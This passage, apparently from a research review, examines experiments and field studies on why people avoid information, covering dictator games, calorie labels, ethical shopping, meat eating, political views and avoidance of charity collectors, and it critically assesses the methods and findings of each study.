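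The quarter that remains after the subtraction can reflect more motives than the term "image concerns" suggests. Some people might avoid looking because they would feel guilty about knowingly taking $6 at another person's expense. Others might fear that looking would make them care more about the recipient and give up money they now want to keep. Neither concern arises in the control condition, so the subtraction doesn't remove these motives. In this game, ignorance that protects a dictator's present values from changing can therefore account for at most that quarter, which also includes ignorance motivated by guilt and self-image.

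However, the subtraction can't detect when someone has more than one reason to stay ignorant. A lazy dictator may also be glad of the excuse, but because she wouldn't look in either version, the method attributes all of her ignorance to laziness. The quarter measures how many more people stay ignorant because their own money is involved, which may be smaller than the number who have some wish not to know.

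The estimates were highest where the sums were largest. They were 34 percent among students in a university laboratory and 29 percent among online participants playing for $6 and $5, compared with 14 to 24 percent when online participants played for a tenth as much. Excuses may matter more when more money is at stake, but the pattern could also be due to chance, since there were about 200 people in each condition online and about 110 in the laboratory.

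### Looking before or after the choice

If dictators stay ignorant to avoid a dilemma, they should be willing to learn the recipient's payoffs once they have chosen. Grossman and van der Weele let one group of dictators look at the payoffs before choosing. Another group could look only after saying what they would do under each possible set of payoffs. A larger share of the first group stayed ignorant, which self-signalling predicts but a concern for outcomes alone does not.

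Inertia doesn't readily explain this result, because looking took as little effort before the choice as after it. Social pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because recipients had the same instructions in both treatments. But dictators who made a choice for each state also had to think about both payoff tables, which may have made them more attentive or curious.

The order in which people learn the facts matters too. *First Show Me the Money* (Moradi and Nesterov, 2017), a preliminary draft, reports an experiment with 628 students in Berlin. When dictators saw their own payoffs first, as is usual, 66 percent chose to reveal the recipient's. When they made that choice before seeing which option paid them more, 85 percent did. Selfish choices fell from 58 percent to 25 percent according to the abstract, or 33 percent according to the results section.

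A dictator planning an excuse would have no reason to behave differently in the reversed order. She knows that one option will pay her €6 and the other €5, and that she will learn which is which before she chooses. If she stays ignorant about the recipient, she can still take the €6 with the same excuse. Moradi and Nesterov think that seeing their own payoff makes people temporarily more selfish.

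Another possibility is that the reversed order removes a shortcut. In the usual order, a dictator can see that A pays her more and choose it immediately. In the reversed order, she can't yet tell which option she wants, so she has to wait for another screen whether she looks or not. Exley and Kessler's results suggest that this would increase looking even if nobody wanted an excuse.

In another version, Moradi and Nesterov showed dictators the recipient's payoffs and hid their own. According to the abstract, 34 percent chose not to learn what they would earn, and 85 percent of those took the option that was better for the recipient. They can't have been looking for an excuse to be selfish. Some may have been protecting a generous intention from temptation. Grossman and Hua describe such behaviour as a commitment device, but add that it is rare and often disappears after slight changes to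 the game. Inertia could also produce this behaviour, since only the recipient's payoffs were on the screen and a person in a hurry would go by those.

In *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022) put some participants under time pressure. In their main study, 212 German students took part in a game where one option paid the decider €8 and the other €5, while the other person's payoffs of €5 or €2 were hidden. Some deciders had unlimited time. Others had eight seconds and lost €1 if they took longer. Deciders with the time limit were more likely to stay ignorant and more likely to choose the €8.

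The time limit had no clear effect on choices when all the payoffs were visible, so haste didn't simply make people selfish. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse had expected time pressure to serve as an excuse for not looking. To test this, they ran a follow-up in which the decider's own payoffs were hidden and the other person's were visible. Nobody needs an excuse for not checking their own earnings, but people under time pressure still avoided the information. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse conclude that people were avoiding a difficult decision rather than seeking an excuse.

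The follow-up counts against the idea that people use the clock as an excuse, but it is weaker evidence that they were avoiding a difficult decision. Someone with eight seconds and a fine for lateness may skip the button only because pressing it and reading the answer takes time. A time limit would therefore increase ignorance whether or not people were avoiding a difficult decision.

### Paying to know and paying not to know

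Offering people money to learn something is a more direct way to measure how much they want to stay ignorant. A lazy or indifferent person should accept if the payment is worth the trouble, so anyone who turns it down probably wants not to know. Grossman and van der Weele varied the price of information in their second experiment. More people stayed ignorant as the price rose, and some gave up money to avoid learning.

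Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, studied prices in much more detail, with 1,559 participants across two experiments. Each participant had an envelope equally likely to be empty or to contain a $10 donation to a malaria charity. She could take $2.50 for herself, hand over the envelope unopened, or open it and then decide. The price of opening it ranged from a $2 charge to a $2 reward.

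Small incentives changed the share of people who opened the envelope by 33 to 41 percentage points, with the largest effects among selfish participants. Moving from a small charge to a small reward had a larger effect in this charity game than among other participants, whose envelopes might contain money for themselves. Serra-Garcia and Szech explain this with a model in which people feel bad about taking the $2.50 if they know they are turning down a real donation.

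Simple indifference predicts much the same pattern. Suppose a participant values each donated dollar at less than 25 cents. She would take the $2.50 even if she knew the envelope was full, so opening it is no use to her. A 10-cent charge should be enough to stop her from opening it, and a 10-cent reward should be enough to persuade her to open it. In the comparison games, opening the envelope was worth $1.25 on average to anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible, so a 10-cent charge or reward should hardly matter.

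This explanation works less well for people who refuse a reward for opening the envelope. In an earlier version of the paper, Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) report that participants were significantly more willing to pay for ignorance than in the games with no moral content. That supports the moral-cost model, although the large response to small rewards suggests that many people's wish not to know is weak. About a week later, the same participants could watch a film about industrial livestock farming before answering questions on it for money. Those who had left the envelope closed were more likely to skip the film. This might reflect a lasting wish to avoid moral information or a lasting lack of interest in it.

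The studies disagree about how well small rewards reduce ignorance. Serra-Garcia and Szech note that earlier experiments, including Grossman and van der Weele's, found that paying people a little to look had only a limited effect, while charging them a little deterred many from looking. Charging had a large effect in a pilot for the ultimatum-game experiment. Ignorance rose from 64 to 95 percent when the information cost 10 cents, although that was a third of the offer the responder was considering.

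*Inconvenient Truths* (2014) reports that ignorance and selfish behaviour increased when the fair option cost the dictator more, but the size of the other person's benefit had little effect. If indifference alone explained the ignorance, both should matter, because for a dictator who weighs the recipient's gain against her own loss, doubling the benefit has the same effect as halving the cost. The stronger response to cost fits a wish to avoid an expensive obligation, but it also fits people paying more attention to the payoffs they could see.

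### What other people do and think

An excuse is more useful if other people accept it. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) tested whether ignorance deflects punishment and, according to Grossman and Hua, found that it could still protect a person from blame. This fits a study by Krupka and Weber, cited by Serra-Garcia and Szech, in which people rated how appropriate each action in the original game was, from −1 to 1. Acting fairly scored 0.97, knowingly harming the recipient scored −0.71, and taking the larger payment without looking scored 0.18, slightly on the acceptable side.

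Observers were less forgiving in the envelope game, where more than 70 percent of participants considered it inappropriate to avoid the information and behave selfishly. A closed envelope is perhaps a worse excuse because it is so obvious that one should open it, whereas a dictator in the original game can say she was busy choosing between A and B. The two sets of ratings show that ignorance could serve as an excuse in the original game, but they don't show why a particular person stays ignorant.

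If people use ignorance as an excuse, they might use it more when they hear that it is common. *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 1,020 Americans. Participants first predicted how many people in earlier experiments had looked. Some then heard that 10, 30 or 70 percent of people in a similar study had stayed ignorant. All three figures came from real experiments. Then all the participants played the hidden-payoff game.

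Ignorance was 8 points lower among those who had heard the 30 percent figure than among those who had heard 70 percent, and 12 points lower among those who had heard 10 percent. Most people followed the reported norm only slightly, but the effect was larger among the 217 participants who had predicted that at least half of people would stay ignorant. For them, hearing that only 10 percent had done so lowered ignorance by about 20 points compared with the other conditions. Hua gives a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but the reported test statistic of 2.76 implies about 0.006, so the evidence is good but weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

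Hua also tested whether people adjust their beliefs to suit themselves. Half of the participants knew from the start that they would play as dictators. The others thought they were only predicting what someone else would do. If people exaggerate how common ignorance is to excuse their own, those who knew they would be choosing should have predicted more of it. The two groups' predictions were almost identical.

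The participants' moral judgements didn't change either. Those who heard that 70 percent had stayed ignorant said that other people would find ignorance more acceptable, but their own opinion of it was no different from the other participants'. Ignorance also didn't increase significantly among people who had expected most others to look and then heard that most had not, although Hua had predicted that this news would make them feel free to stay ignorant.

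Still, people who expected others to stay ignorant were much more likely to do so themselves. Among participants who heard no figure, 63 percent of those who expected others to stay ignorant did so, compared with 22 percent of those who expected most people to look. Since knowing about the coming choice had no effect on predictions, the most likely explanation is that people guessed what others would do by imagining what they would do themselves.

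The test may have been too weak to reveal self-serving beliefs. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions, which may have discouraged self-serving ones, although a separate trial without the bonus produced similar answers. Hua also cautions that people may distort their beliefs more when the stakes are higher or the facts more ambiguous. Only 32 percent of those who heard no figure stayed ignorant, compared with more than 60 percent in studies with similar participants. Asking people what others do may have made them think about what they ought to do, so that fewer of them wanted an excuse.

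Hua has planned an experiment to test whether predicting other people's behaviour reduces ignorance. In *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design* (2025), a plan registered before the main data collection, some participants make the prediction before playing, some make it afterwards, and some answer an unrelated question, such as how much coffee people drink. If predicting does reduce ignorance, Hua's first experiment looked for self-serving beliefs among people whom the question had already made more scrupulous.

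Serra-Garcia and Szech found that norm messages had no significant effect on how many people opened the envelope. This is compatible with Hua's result, because Hua told people what others had done, while the messages in the envelope game appealed to what people think one should do. A message that criticised ignorance and selfishness increased donations, but it also seemed to make selfish participants less interested in the envelope's contents, though the evidence for this was marginal. Vu suggests that moralising can make people more inclined to stay ignorant because it threatens their self-image. That would explain the reduced interest, but the idea needs to be tested separately.

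### How much ignorance is an excuse?

One of Exley and Kessler's studies included enough versions of the game to break its ignorance down step by step. Each row of the table removes one more possible reason for not looking:

| Version of the game | Didn't look | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's own money is at stake | 65% | |
| Both payments go to strangers | 52% | −13 points |
| The strangers' interests never conflict | 45% | −7 points |
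| People must first say whether they want to look | 20% | −25 points |

On this breakdown, about a fifth of the ignorance depends on the dictator having something to excuse. About a tenth may come from a dislike of hard choices or bad news, although that share was too small to distinguish from chance in this study alone. Nearly two fifths disappears when people have to answer a question before going on, which points to inertia. The remaining three tenths has no clear explanation, but it could include random clicking, confusion, and indifference to what two strangers earn.

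The share of ignorance due to indifference is the hardest to estimate. About a third of Exley and Kessler's informed dictators were selfish, and none of them had a practical use for the information. If all such dictators stayed ignorant in the ordinary game, they would account for about half of the ignorance there. But more than half of the people playing only for themselves didn't look either, so many of the selfish dictators might not have pressed the button even if they had wanted to know.

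The table describes online workers, who may be in more of a hurry than students in a laboratory. In the student sample, excuses account for a larger share, about a third. In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, people stayed ignorant almost as often when dividing money between two charities as when their own money was involved, so the same subtraction would leave only about a tenth for excuses. But choosing between the charities was itself a dilemma, which may have given people another reason not to look.

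In Larson and Capra's folder experiment, by contrast, more than half of the dictators chose to stay ignorant. Only 21 to 25 percent did in the later experiments that made people choose, but those experiments were much larger, so their figures deserve more weight. Grossman and van der Weele's results are harder to dismiss, because inertia can't easily explain why some of their dictators gave up money to avoid knowing, or why people were more willing to look once they had made their choice. But neither finding shows what share of ordinary ignorance has the same motive.

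Excuses probably account for between a tenth and a third of the ignorance in these games, and inertia for more, at least online. The harm caused by ignorance depends on whether the dictator would have chosen fairly had she known the consequences. A fair-minded dictator who doesn't look because she is lazy costs the recipient as much as one who wants an excuse, while an indifferent dictator would have taken the money anyway.

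## Experiments and surveys on avoiding information that would change a preference

A dictator who presses the button learns one small fact, which is unlikely to give her a new value. Learning about the labour practices behind a pair of jeans or the intelligence of pigs, or hearing an opponent's arguments about same-sex marriage, could do more to change what a person wants. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied how people avoid facts and arguments like these.

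### Cake and an unpleasant bet

In *Closing Your Eyes to Follow Your Heart*, Kaitlin Woolley and Jane Risen (2018) studied whether people avoid relevant information so that they can keep following an intuitive preference. In one experiment, which Woolley describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people imagined celebrating with friends and wanting a molten chocolate cake. Before ordering, they could learn how many calories it had. Sixty-three percent chose not to, according to *Strategic ignorance of health risk* (Nordström, Thunström and colleagues, 2020).

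Woolley and Risen later told people a calorie figure whether or not they had wanted to know it. Those who learned that the cake had 700 calories were more likely to turn it down than those who learned that it had 385, even among people who had wanted to avoid the information. Someone indifferent to calories would have ignored the figure, so many of these people were avoiding information that mattered to them. Their concern for their health or weight was a triggered value, because they already had it and learning the number led them to act on it.

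People in the cake experiment may have avoided the number to protect their decision to order, or only to protect the pleasure of eating. To separate these motives, Woolley and Risen offered people a bet that paid between $0 and $25 if a sympathetic student did badly in a class. The bet cost nothing, but most people disliked the idea of profiting from his failure. Half could accept or refuse it, and the other half had to take it. Everyone could find out the exact payout first, and people who had a choice about the bet declined to find out more often than those who didn't.

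If people had avoided the payout only because it was distasteful, those who had to take the bet should have avoided it at least as much. But another explanation for the difference is that those who had to take the bet would receive the money and may have been curious about the amount, while those certain to refuse had no use for the figure. Indifference doesn't explain another result in the 2018 article, which is that people were more willing to learn a payout after making their decision than before, although by then it was useless to them. A wish to protect the decision would explain this.

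The bet also triggers a value, an ordinary liking for money. The person who refuses to hear the payout is protecting a decent impulse from her own self-interest, the reverse of the dictator game.

Ahmadi, Hatami and Rangraz (2019), in *Information Avoidance: A Strategy to Facilitate Emotional Decision Making*, adapted the idea for Iran. They sent text messages to 30,000 phone subscribers in Tehran and Karaj and analysed the answers of 383 adults. Each imagined a bet that would pay if Iran's football team lost an important World Cup match and cost nothing if it won. Of these adults, 67.4 percent said they did not want to know the payout. The researchers then told everyone the payout, which was 50,000, 500,000 or 5 million tomans, and the amount influenced whether people took the bet.

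People who said they had little need for the money were more likely to avoid the figure. Ahmadi and colleagues treat a low need for money as a sign of a strong emotional preference against the bet. But people who don't need the money also have less reason to ask about it, so indifference would explain this result equally well. The bet was also hypothetical, and only a small fraction of those who got the message took part.

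### A real lunch in Copenhagen

The cake and the Iranian bet were hypothetical, but Nordström and colleagues served real lunches to 201 adults in Copenhagen. Everyone chose between chicken with pasta and roast beef with quinoa, knowing that one meal had 500 calories and the other 890, but not which was which. The researchers then let 96 of them choose between an envelope containing the answer and one containing a blank sheet. Anyone who learned the answer could switch meals.

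Of the 96 people who could choose whether to know, 46 percent (about 44) opened the blank one. On average, they ate more calories than they would have if informed. The 96 as a group ate as much as people who received no information. Optional information therefore did almost nothing to reduce eating in this experiment, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

*Strategic self-ignorance*, an earlier experiment in which people also ate real ready meals, suggested that weak self-control was one reason for ignoring the calories. In Copenhagen, people with low self-control were no more likely than others to choose the blank sheet. Nordström and colleagues instead propose that people stay ignorant so they can persuade themselves their meal is the light one. As this theory predicts, people who chose the blank sheet estimated fewer calories in their meal than people who had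 no choice about staying uninformed.

That comparison has a weakness, because some people may have already believed that their meal was the light one and so saw little reason to check. That belief would lead them to give low estimates and eat more, without their having persuaded themselves of anything. Asking for an estimate before offering the envelopes would help settle this, but the researchers asked only after the meal.

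### Shoppers who care and don't ask

Ehrich and Irwin (2005), in *Willful Ignorance in the Request for Product Attribute Information*, studied whether people seek and use facts about how companies treat other people and the environment. According to Ehrich's dissertation, they compared how often people ask for an ethical fact about a product, such as whether its maker uses child labour, with how much people use that fact when they have it. To measure use, the researchers had people judge a series of products that differed in several attributes at once, and worked out how much each attribute influenced the judgements.

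People asked for the ethical information less often than they used it when it was given to them. This gap was especially large among people who cared about the issue, and it seemed to come from a wish to avoid negative emotions, mainly anger. The finding appears to contradict results from the dictator game, in which people who choose to get the information are more generous on average than people who are given it by the experimenter.

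The contradiction arises partly because Ehrich and Irwin define avoidance as not asking for information that one would use. A shopper who doesn't care about child labour wouldn't use information about it, so she can't count as avoiding it, however rarely she asks. The result shows that indifference can't explain every failure to ask, and that many shoppers already hold the value that would lead them to use the information. It doesn't show that people who care ask less often than people who don't.

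The measure of use may exaggerate how strong that value is. People are more likely to take child labour seriously when a description lists it next to the price, and they may also want to look good to the researchers. If seeing the attribute makes them care more about it, some of what looks like the triggering of an existing value is a small change in their values.

In *Do Less Ethical Consumers Denigrate More Ethical Consumers?*, Zane, Irwin and Reczek asked what happens after people ignore such information. In their first study, 147 students evaluated four brands of jeans that differed in style, wash, price and one other attribute, which was the use of child labour for some students and delivery time for others. Each student could open one of six envelopes, each covering a different pair of attributes.

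Three of the six envelopes included the fourth attribute, so about half the students would have seen it if they had picked at random. Only nine students across both groups did. Students passed over delivery time nearly as readily as child labour, so most of them may simply have wanted to know about style and price.

The design also gave the students an excuse, since they could tell themselves that they had only one envelope. Woolley and Risen (2021), in *Hiding from the Truth*, tested this kind of excuse in seven studies with 4,271 participants and found that more people avoided information when they had an excuse. The idea comes from an older experiment, described in Chicago Booth Review, in which people chose between two rooms to watch a film, one with a person in a wheelchair and one empty. People avoided the person in the wheelchair when the rooms were showing different films, because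 they could then claim to be choosing the film.

After choosing their envelopes, Zane's students rated the kind of consumer who would research the attribute they had ignored. Each score was the ratings on positive traits minus the ratings on negative ones. Scores averaged −2.65 for people who research labour practices and 1.28 for people who research delivery times. Zane and colleagues conclude that the students disparaged ethical shoppers because the comparison threatened them. However, the four negative traits were odd, boring, preachy and vegetarian, and a student could guess, perhaps correctly, that ethical shoppers are more often vegetarian without feeling threatened by them.

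In the later studies, students who belittled ethical shoppers then reported less anger at companies that broke the ethical rule, and less intention to behave ethically themselves. Zane and colleagues suggest that people infer from their own scorn that they must not care very much. If so, ignorance can change a value that the information would only have triggered. A shopper who avoids reading the label so she can keep her coat might come to care less about factory workers without meaning to.

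### Meat

Many people like meat and dislike the idea of animals suffering for it, which psychologists call the meat paradox. Onwezen and van der Weele (2016), in *When Indifference Is Ambivalence*, surveyed consumers to separate those who don't care about the problems of meat from those who care but choose to ignore them. According to Faunalytics' *Meat Eating And Strategic Ignorance*, Onwezen and van der Weele argue that researchers often overestimate how many consumers are indifferent. The idea grew out of interviews by van der Weele and Ruissen (2013), who asked fifteen Dutch consumers what they did and did not want to know about food, including how farmers use antibiotics and raise fast-growing chickens.

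If a consumer already objects to animal suffering, facts about farming would trigger that value. Such people are hard to identify in surveys because they have to admit both that they care and that they would rather not think about it. Some respondents may say they care because it sounds better, while others may say they are indifferent because that is more comfortable than admitting to a conflict.

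*Unpalatable truths*, a set of studies in Britain and the United States, relies less on self-reports. People more committed to eating meat were quicker to close internet pop-ups about the minds of animals raised for food. But commitment made little difference to how people approached information about the minds of pets or unintelligent food animals. This counts against a general lack of interest in animals as the explanation, and shows that the committed meat eaters were avoiding the facts most likely to make eating meat uncomfortable.

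It is less clear how learning about pigs' intelligence would have affected the people who avoided the information. A meat eater who already believes that intelligent animals deserve better treatment would be applying an existing value to pigs. Someone who has never believed that might start to care about pigs, which would be a change in values. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by how quickly a person closes a pop-up.

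### Giving up money to avoid the other side

Political arguments are more likely to change values, because they are often meant to. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, let supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage choose between reading statements from their own side to enter a draw for $7 and reading statements from the other side to enter a draw for $10. A little over 60 percent chose their own side and the smaller prize, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups.

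People gave up much less than $3 each on average, because the extra $3 came only with winning the draw. Still, laziness can't explain the choice, because both options required reading. In further studies on elections and other contested issues, Frimer and colleagues found that people weren't avoiding the other side because they already knew its views well.

When Frimer and colleagues asked people what they expected from listening to opponents, respondents mentioned effort, frustration and harm to their relationship with the speaker. These are mostly drawbacks of hearing a view while continuing to reject it. Fear of being persuaded may be rare, or people may not like to admit that an opponent could persuade them. The experiment shows people avoiding information that could change their values, but probably not in order to prevent that change.

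### Do people predict their own reactions correctly?

A person who avoids information because it would upset her is relying on a prediction of how much it will upset her. Suppose hearing an opponent would benefit her by 3 units, and she expects the irritation to harm her by 5. She is right to refuse, given what she expects. If the irritation would harm her by only 2, refusing leaves her 1 unit worse off than listening would.

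*Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) reports five studies, with 2,455 participants in total, which found that people overestimated how bad opposing political views would make them feel. Hillary Clinton voters expected to feel worse after watching Donald Trump's inaugural address than they did. Democrats and Republicans made the same error about speeches by the other party's senators. Correcting these forecasts reduced people's preference for hearing their own side by 24 to 34 percent.

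Correcting the mistaken forecasts reduced avoidance, which shows that they were causing some of it. At least two thirds of the preference remained. People may have had other reasons for it, such as thinking that their own side is better informed, or they may not have fully believed the correction.

The error seems to arise because people underestimate how much they will agree with their opponents. Avoidance is therefore less reasonable for someone who fears being irritated. It may be more reasonable for someone who wants to keep her present politics, because she may be underestimating the risk that the other side will change her mind. Still, agreeing with a few of a senator's remarks is a much smaller change than switching political sides.

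People may also underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people about how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, or would change in the next one. People of all ages reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted for themselves. Respondents may have exaggerated past change rather than underestimated future change. But if people do underestimate future change, they will tend to avoid value-changing information less often than their present values would justify.

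Avoiders seem to do better at predicting which way a simple fact will sway them. The people who didn't want to know the calories were right that a high figure might lead them to skip the cake. It is harder to say what they got wrong, if anything. In Chicago Booth Review's *When Should You Choose to Be Ignorant?* (2026), an interview about this research, Risen says that the mistake could be either avoiding the information or being influenced by it. Someone may think that calories shouldn't matter on her birthday and also know that they would affect her choice if she saw the number.

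That is a reasonable defence of ignorance, and it doesn't depend on a change of values. Good's theorem assumes that a person can rely on her later self to do what now seems best. The woman with the birthday cake can't, because the number would influence her more than she thinks it should. She could avoid the problem by ordering before she sees the number, although seeing it might still spoil the taste.

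Risen also describes recent experiments with American children aged five to ten, which suggest that people have to learn to use such forecasts when they choose. The five- and six-year-olds wanted all the information, even when it would disappoint them. When the researchers presented the task as a happiness game, children of the same age avoided bad news. They could already tell what would upset them, but didn't consider it until someone gave them a reason to. In a version of the dictator game played for stickers, the older children avoided learning what the other child would get. The youngest did not, and often took the larger share knowing that it was bad for the other child.

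### When people receive the information anyway

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to a lesson on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, had the option of watching a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then collected 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

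The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second.

The receipts are better evidence than the questionnaire, because a student buying lunch has little reason to please a philosophy teacher. But they measure behaviour, and people can change what they buy without changing what they value. Some students may have already objected to cruelty and learned that factory farms were cruel. Others may have accepted a new moral principle, or wanted meat as much as ever but felt too guilty to buy it. The difference in opinion on the questionnaire makes a change in moral judgement plausible, but its single question can't distinguish a new principle from an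 old one applied to new facts.

Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020), in *Eating to Save the Planet*, used a more factual lesson. They randomly assigned students at an American college to a 50-minute talk on meat's contribution to climate change and its effects on health, or to a talk on an unrelated subject. Dining-hall records covering 49,301 meals showed that the talk on meat lowered the chance of buying a meal with meat by 4.6 percentage points. In a 2023 follow-up, the researchers reported a reduction of 5.6 points over three years, with no sign that it was fading.

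Since the talk was mainly about consequences, the simplest explanation is that it triggered concerns the students already had about the climate or their own health. Such a concern can last as long as the person remembers the fact, so the length of the effect does not by itself show a deeper change, such as a new taste or seeing oneself as a person who eats little meat. One test would be for the college to serve meat that was harmless to the climate and no worse for health. Students who had only been acting on old concerns should go back to eating meat, while those whose tastes had changed should not.

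No one asked the students in either experiment beforehand whether they would rather skip the lesson. The averages therefore include students who were curious, students who didn't care and students who would have skipped it if they could. The last group might have argued with every claim, or they might have changed the most, as the people who avoided calorie figures presumably feared they would themselves.

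Hearing opposing views doesn't always move people towards them. Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, paid American Twitter users $11 to spend a month following an automated account that repeated messages from the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, though that change could have been due to chance. A partisan who avoided such messages to protect her views may have been guarding against a change that was unlikely to happen.

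People can also forget the information after they learn it. *That's Not How I Remember It* (Reczek, Irwin, Zane and Ehrich, 2018) reports an experiment in which 236 students memorised which brands of desk used sustainable wood and which used wood from endangered rainforests. Fifteen minutes later, they made more mistakes about the rainforest desks than about the sustainable ones. A shopper who hears about a coat's factory long before she buys the coat may therefore behave much as if she had never known.

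### Asking people what they would rather not know

Experiments like these observe one refusal at a time. In *Measuring Information Preferences*, a 2019 manuscript published as a journal article in 2021, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein used a questionnaire to try to measure people's general tendency to avoid information. Respondents considered situations in which they could learn something about their health, finances or how others see them, and said how much they would want to know. Many preferred not to know even when the information was free.

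Questionnaires of this kind are useful only if the answers match what people do. A draft of *Measuring Information Preferences* reports that scores predicted a real decision to get or avoid information in each of the three areas, and some decisions in unrelated areas. A person's preferences were fairly stable over time but differed between areas, so someone who avoids medical results may still check her investments every day.

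The scale is less helpful for finding people who protect their values. Its three areas mostly concern facts about the respondent, such as a risk of illness or a bad investment, which threaten her peace of mind more than her goals. A better questionnaire for this purpose would ask whether she would watch a film that might put her off meat, or read an essay that might change her politics. It would also have to ask how she expected them to affect her, since she may refuse because she expects to be bored.

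## Avoidance observed outside the laboratory

A participant in a dictator game who doesn't press the button to reveal the other player's payoff gives up very little. Outside the laboratory, people go out of their way to avoid charity collectors, leave a fatal disease undiagnosed for years, and stop checking their savings.

### A knock at the door

In 2008, students went door to door in wealthy towns around Chicago, collecting for a well-liked local children's hospital and for a hurricane research centre in another state. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, used the collection to find out whether people give because they want to or because they dislike saying no. One group of the 7,668 households had no warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier with the time of the visit. A third group's flyer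 also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

If people enjoy giving, a warning should make them more likely to be at home and to give, but if they give only under pressure, it should make them hide. Without a flyer, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by 9 percent, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23 percent.

The plain flyer had no clear effect on giving, perhaps because some willing givers stayed home for the visit while some reluctant ones stayed away. The box reduced the share of households that gave by 28 percent for the hospital, from a base of 7 percent, and by 40 percent for the hurricane centre, from a base of 5 percent. Gifts of $10 or less fell by roughly half, while larger gifts held steady.

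The evidence that people avoided the collectors is stronger than the evidence that they gave less. In the raw figures, 7.9 percent of households with the box gave to the hospital, compared with 6.8 percent of those with no warning. Adjusting for who was collecting, where and when turns this increase into a drop. The adjusted drop is statistically significant for the two charities together but not for the hospital alone.

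Some people may have been willing to give but unwilling to spend time with a stranger. They could have given by mail or online, but only one household in the experiment did. DellaVigna and colleagues take this as a sign of social pressure, although few people would bother to mail a $5 gift.

They also doubt that people were protecting their image, because about one household in ten openly told the collector to stay away by ticking the box. But asking not to be disturbed is easier to excuse than refusing to help sick children, because someone who ticks the box can tell herself that she likes her privacy.

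DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing a collector in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 when the collection was for the hospital and $1.40 when it was for the hurricane centre. They also estimate that half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit. These figures depend on their model of why people give. If the figures are roughly right, many of the people who hid were acting sensibly by their own standards.

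### Two doors and a bell

Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, studied shoppers at a supermarket near Boston over four days in December 2009. Collectors for the Salvation Army, a Christian charity, rang bells at one or both of the two main doors. Half the time they said nothing and avoided eye contact. The rest of the time they looked at each shopper, wished them a merry Christmas and said, "Please give today."

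Few shoppers avoided a silent collector. When a collector at just one door asked for donations, about a third fewer people used that door than when she was silent. Asking also increased the number of givers by 55 percent and the money they gave by 69 percent, because a larger share of the people who still passed her gave.

It isn't certain where the missing shoppers went, because traffic at the other main door hardly changed. The researchers had overlooked a third entrance, around the corner by a recycling area, and had to infer that people used it. They returned in the summer of 2013 and counted shoppers at all three doors with no collectors present. Traffic was steady across the same time slots, so differences between busy and quiet hours are less likely to explain the original result.

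In a replication in Alaska, which Andreoni and colleagues describe, people also avoided a collector who spoke, though fewer did so. They avoided him most in temperatures just above freezing and not at all in severe cold. In Boston, the detour to the third door was about 70 feet, which Andreoni and colleagues value at eight cents of a shopper's time. Many people will apparently accept a small inconvenience to avoid being asked, but not a large one.

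Most of the Boston avoiders seem to have been people who would have refused. The first door had slightly more givers when the second door was free than when both had collectors. It should have had fewer if many of the avoiders would have given when they couldn't escape. But this evidence is weak, because almost as many people seem to have escaped through the third door when both main doors had collectors as through the second door when it was free.

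### A request is not a fact

The collectors' script deliberately gave shoppers no information. A shopper who heard the bell from the car park already knew that the Salvation Army wanted money, and she would have learned nothing more by walking past the collector. By taking a detour, she avoided a situation in which keeping her money meant refusing someone to his face. She wasn't turning down evidence, so Good's theorem has no bearing on her detour.

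The Chicago flyer told people about the collection before they decided whether to answer the door. DellaVigna and colleagues (2012) expect their results to extend to other high-pressure appeals, such as phone campaigns and charity banquets, but less so to letters. A letter can contain the same facts as a visit, but the reader can throw it away without anyone seeing.

The closest laboratory counterpart is a dictator game that people can leave. Andreoni and colleagues cite several experiments in which some dictators gave up part of their money to leave. A dictator who leaves avoids the choice itself, whereas one who doesn't press the button still chooses, but with less information.

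Still, avoiding a request can serve the same purpose as avoiding a fact. A shopper may believe she ought to help when someone asks her directly. If nobody asks, that belief doesn't affect what she does, much as concern for factory workers doesn't affect what she buys if she hasn't read the label.

Andreoni and colleagues suggest another motive, which resembles fear of a changed value. In the car park, a shopper can decide calmly how much to give. She may foresee that a direct appeal will stir her sympathy and make her give more than she now wants to. She is then like the dictator who expects to care more about the recipient once she looks. But if most avoiders would have refused even if asked, more of them were probably trying to avoid guilt than to keep themselves from giving more.

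### Norwegians and the climate

Field evidence about avoiding morally awkward facts is thinner. Vu cites a 2006 article by the sociologist Kari Norgaard as evidence that Norwegians who benefit from the oil industry remain oblivious to its effects on the climate. The article's title quotes the phrase "We don't really want to know", which suggests they aren't simply ignorant, because people who don't want to know must already suspect that there is something to find out.

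Neighbours can help each other stay ignorant by not raising a subject, which Norgaard calls "socially organized denial" in her subtitle. The dictator in a laboratory game is alone at a computer and has to stay ignorant by herself. An ethnographer can notice a shared silence that an experiment with one decision-maker would miss.

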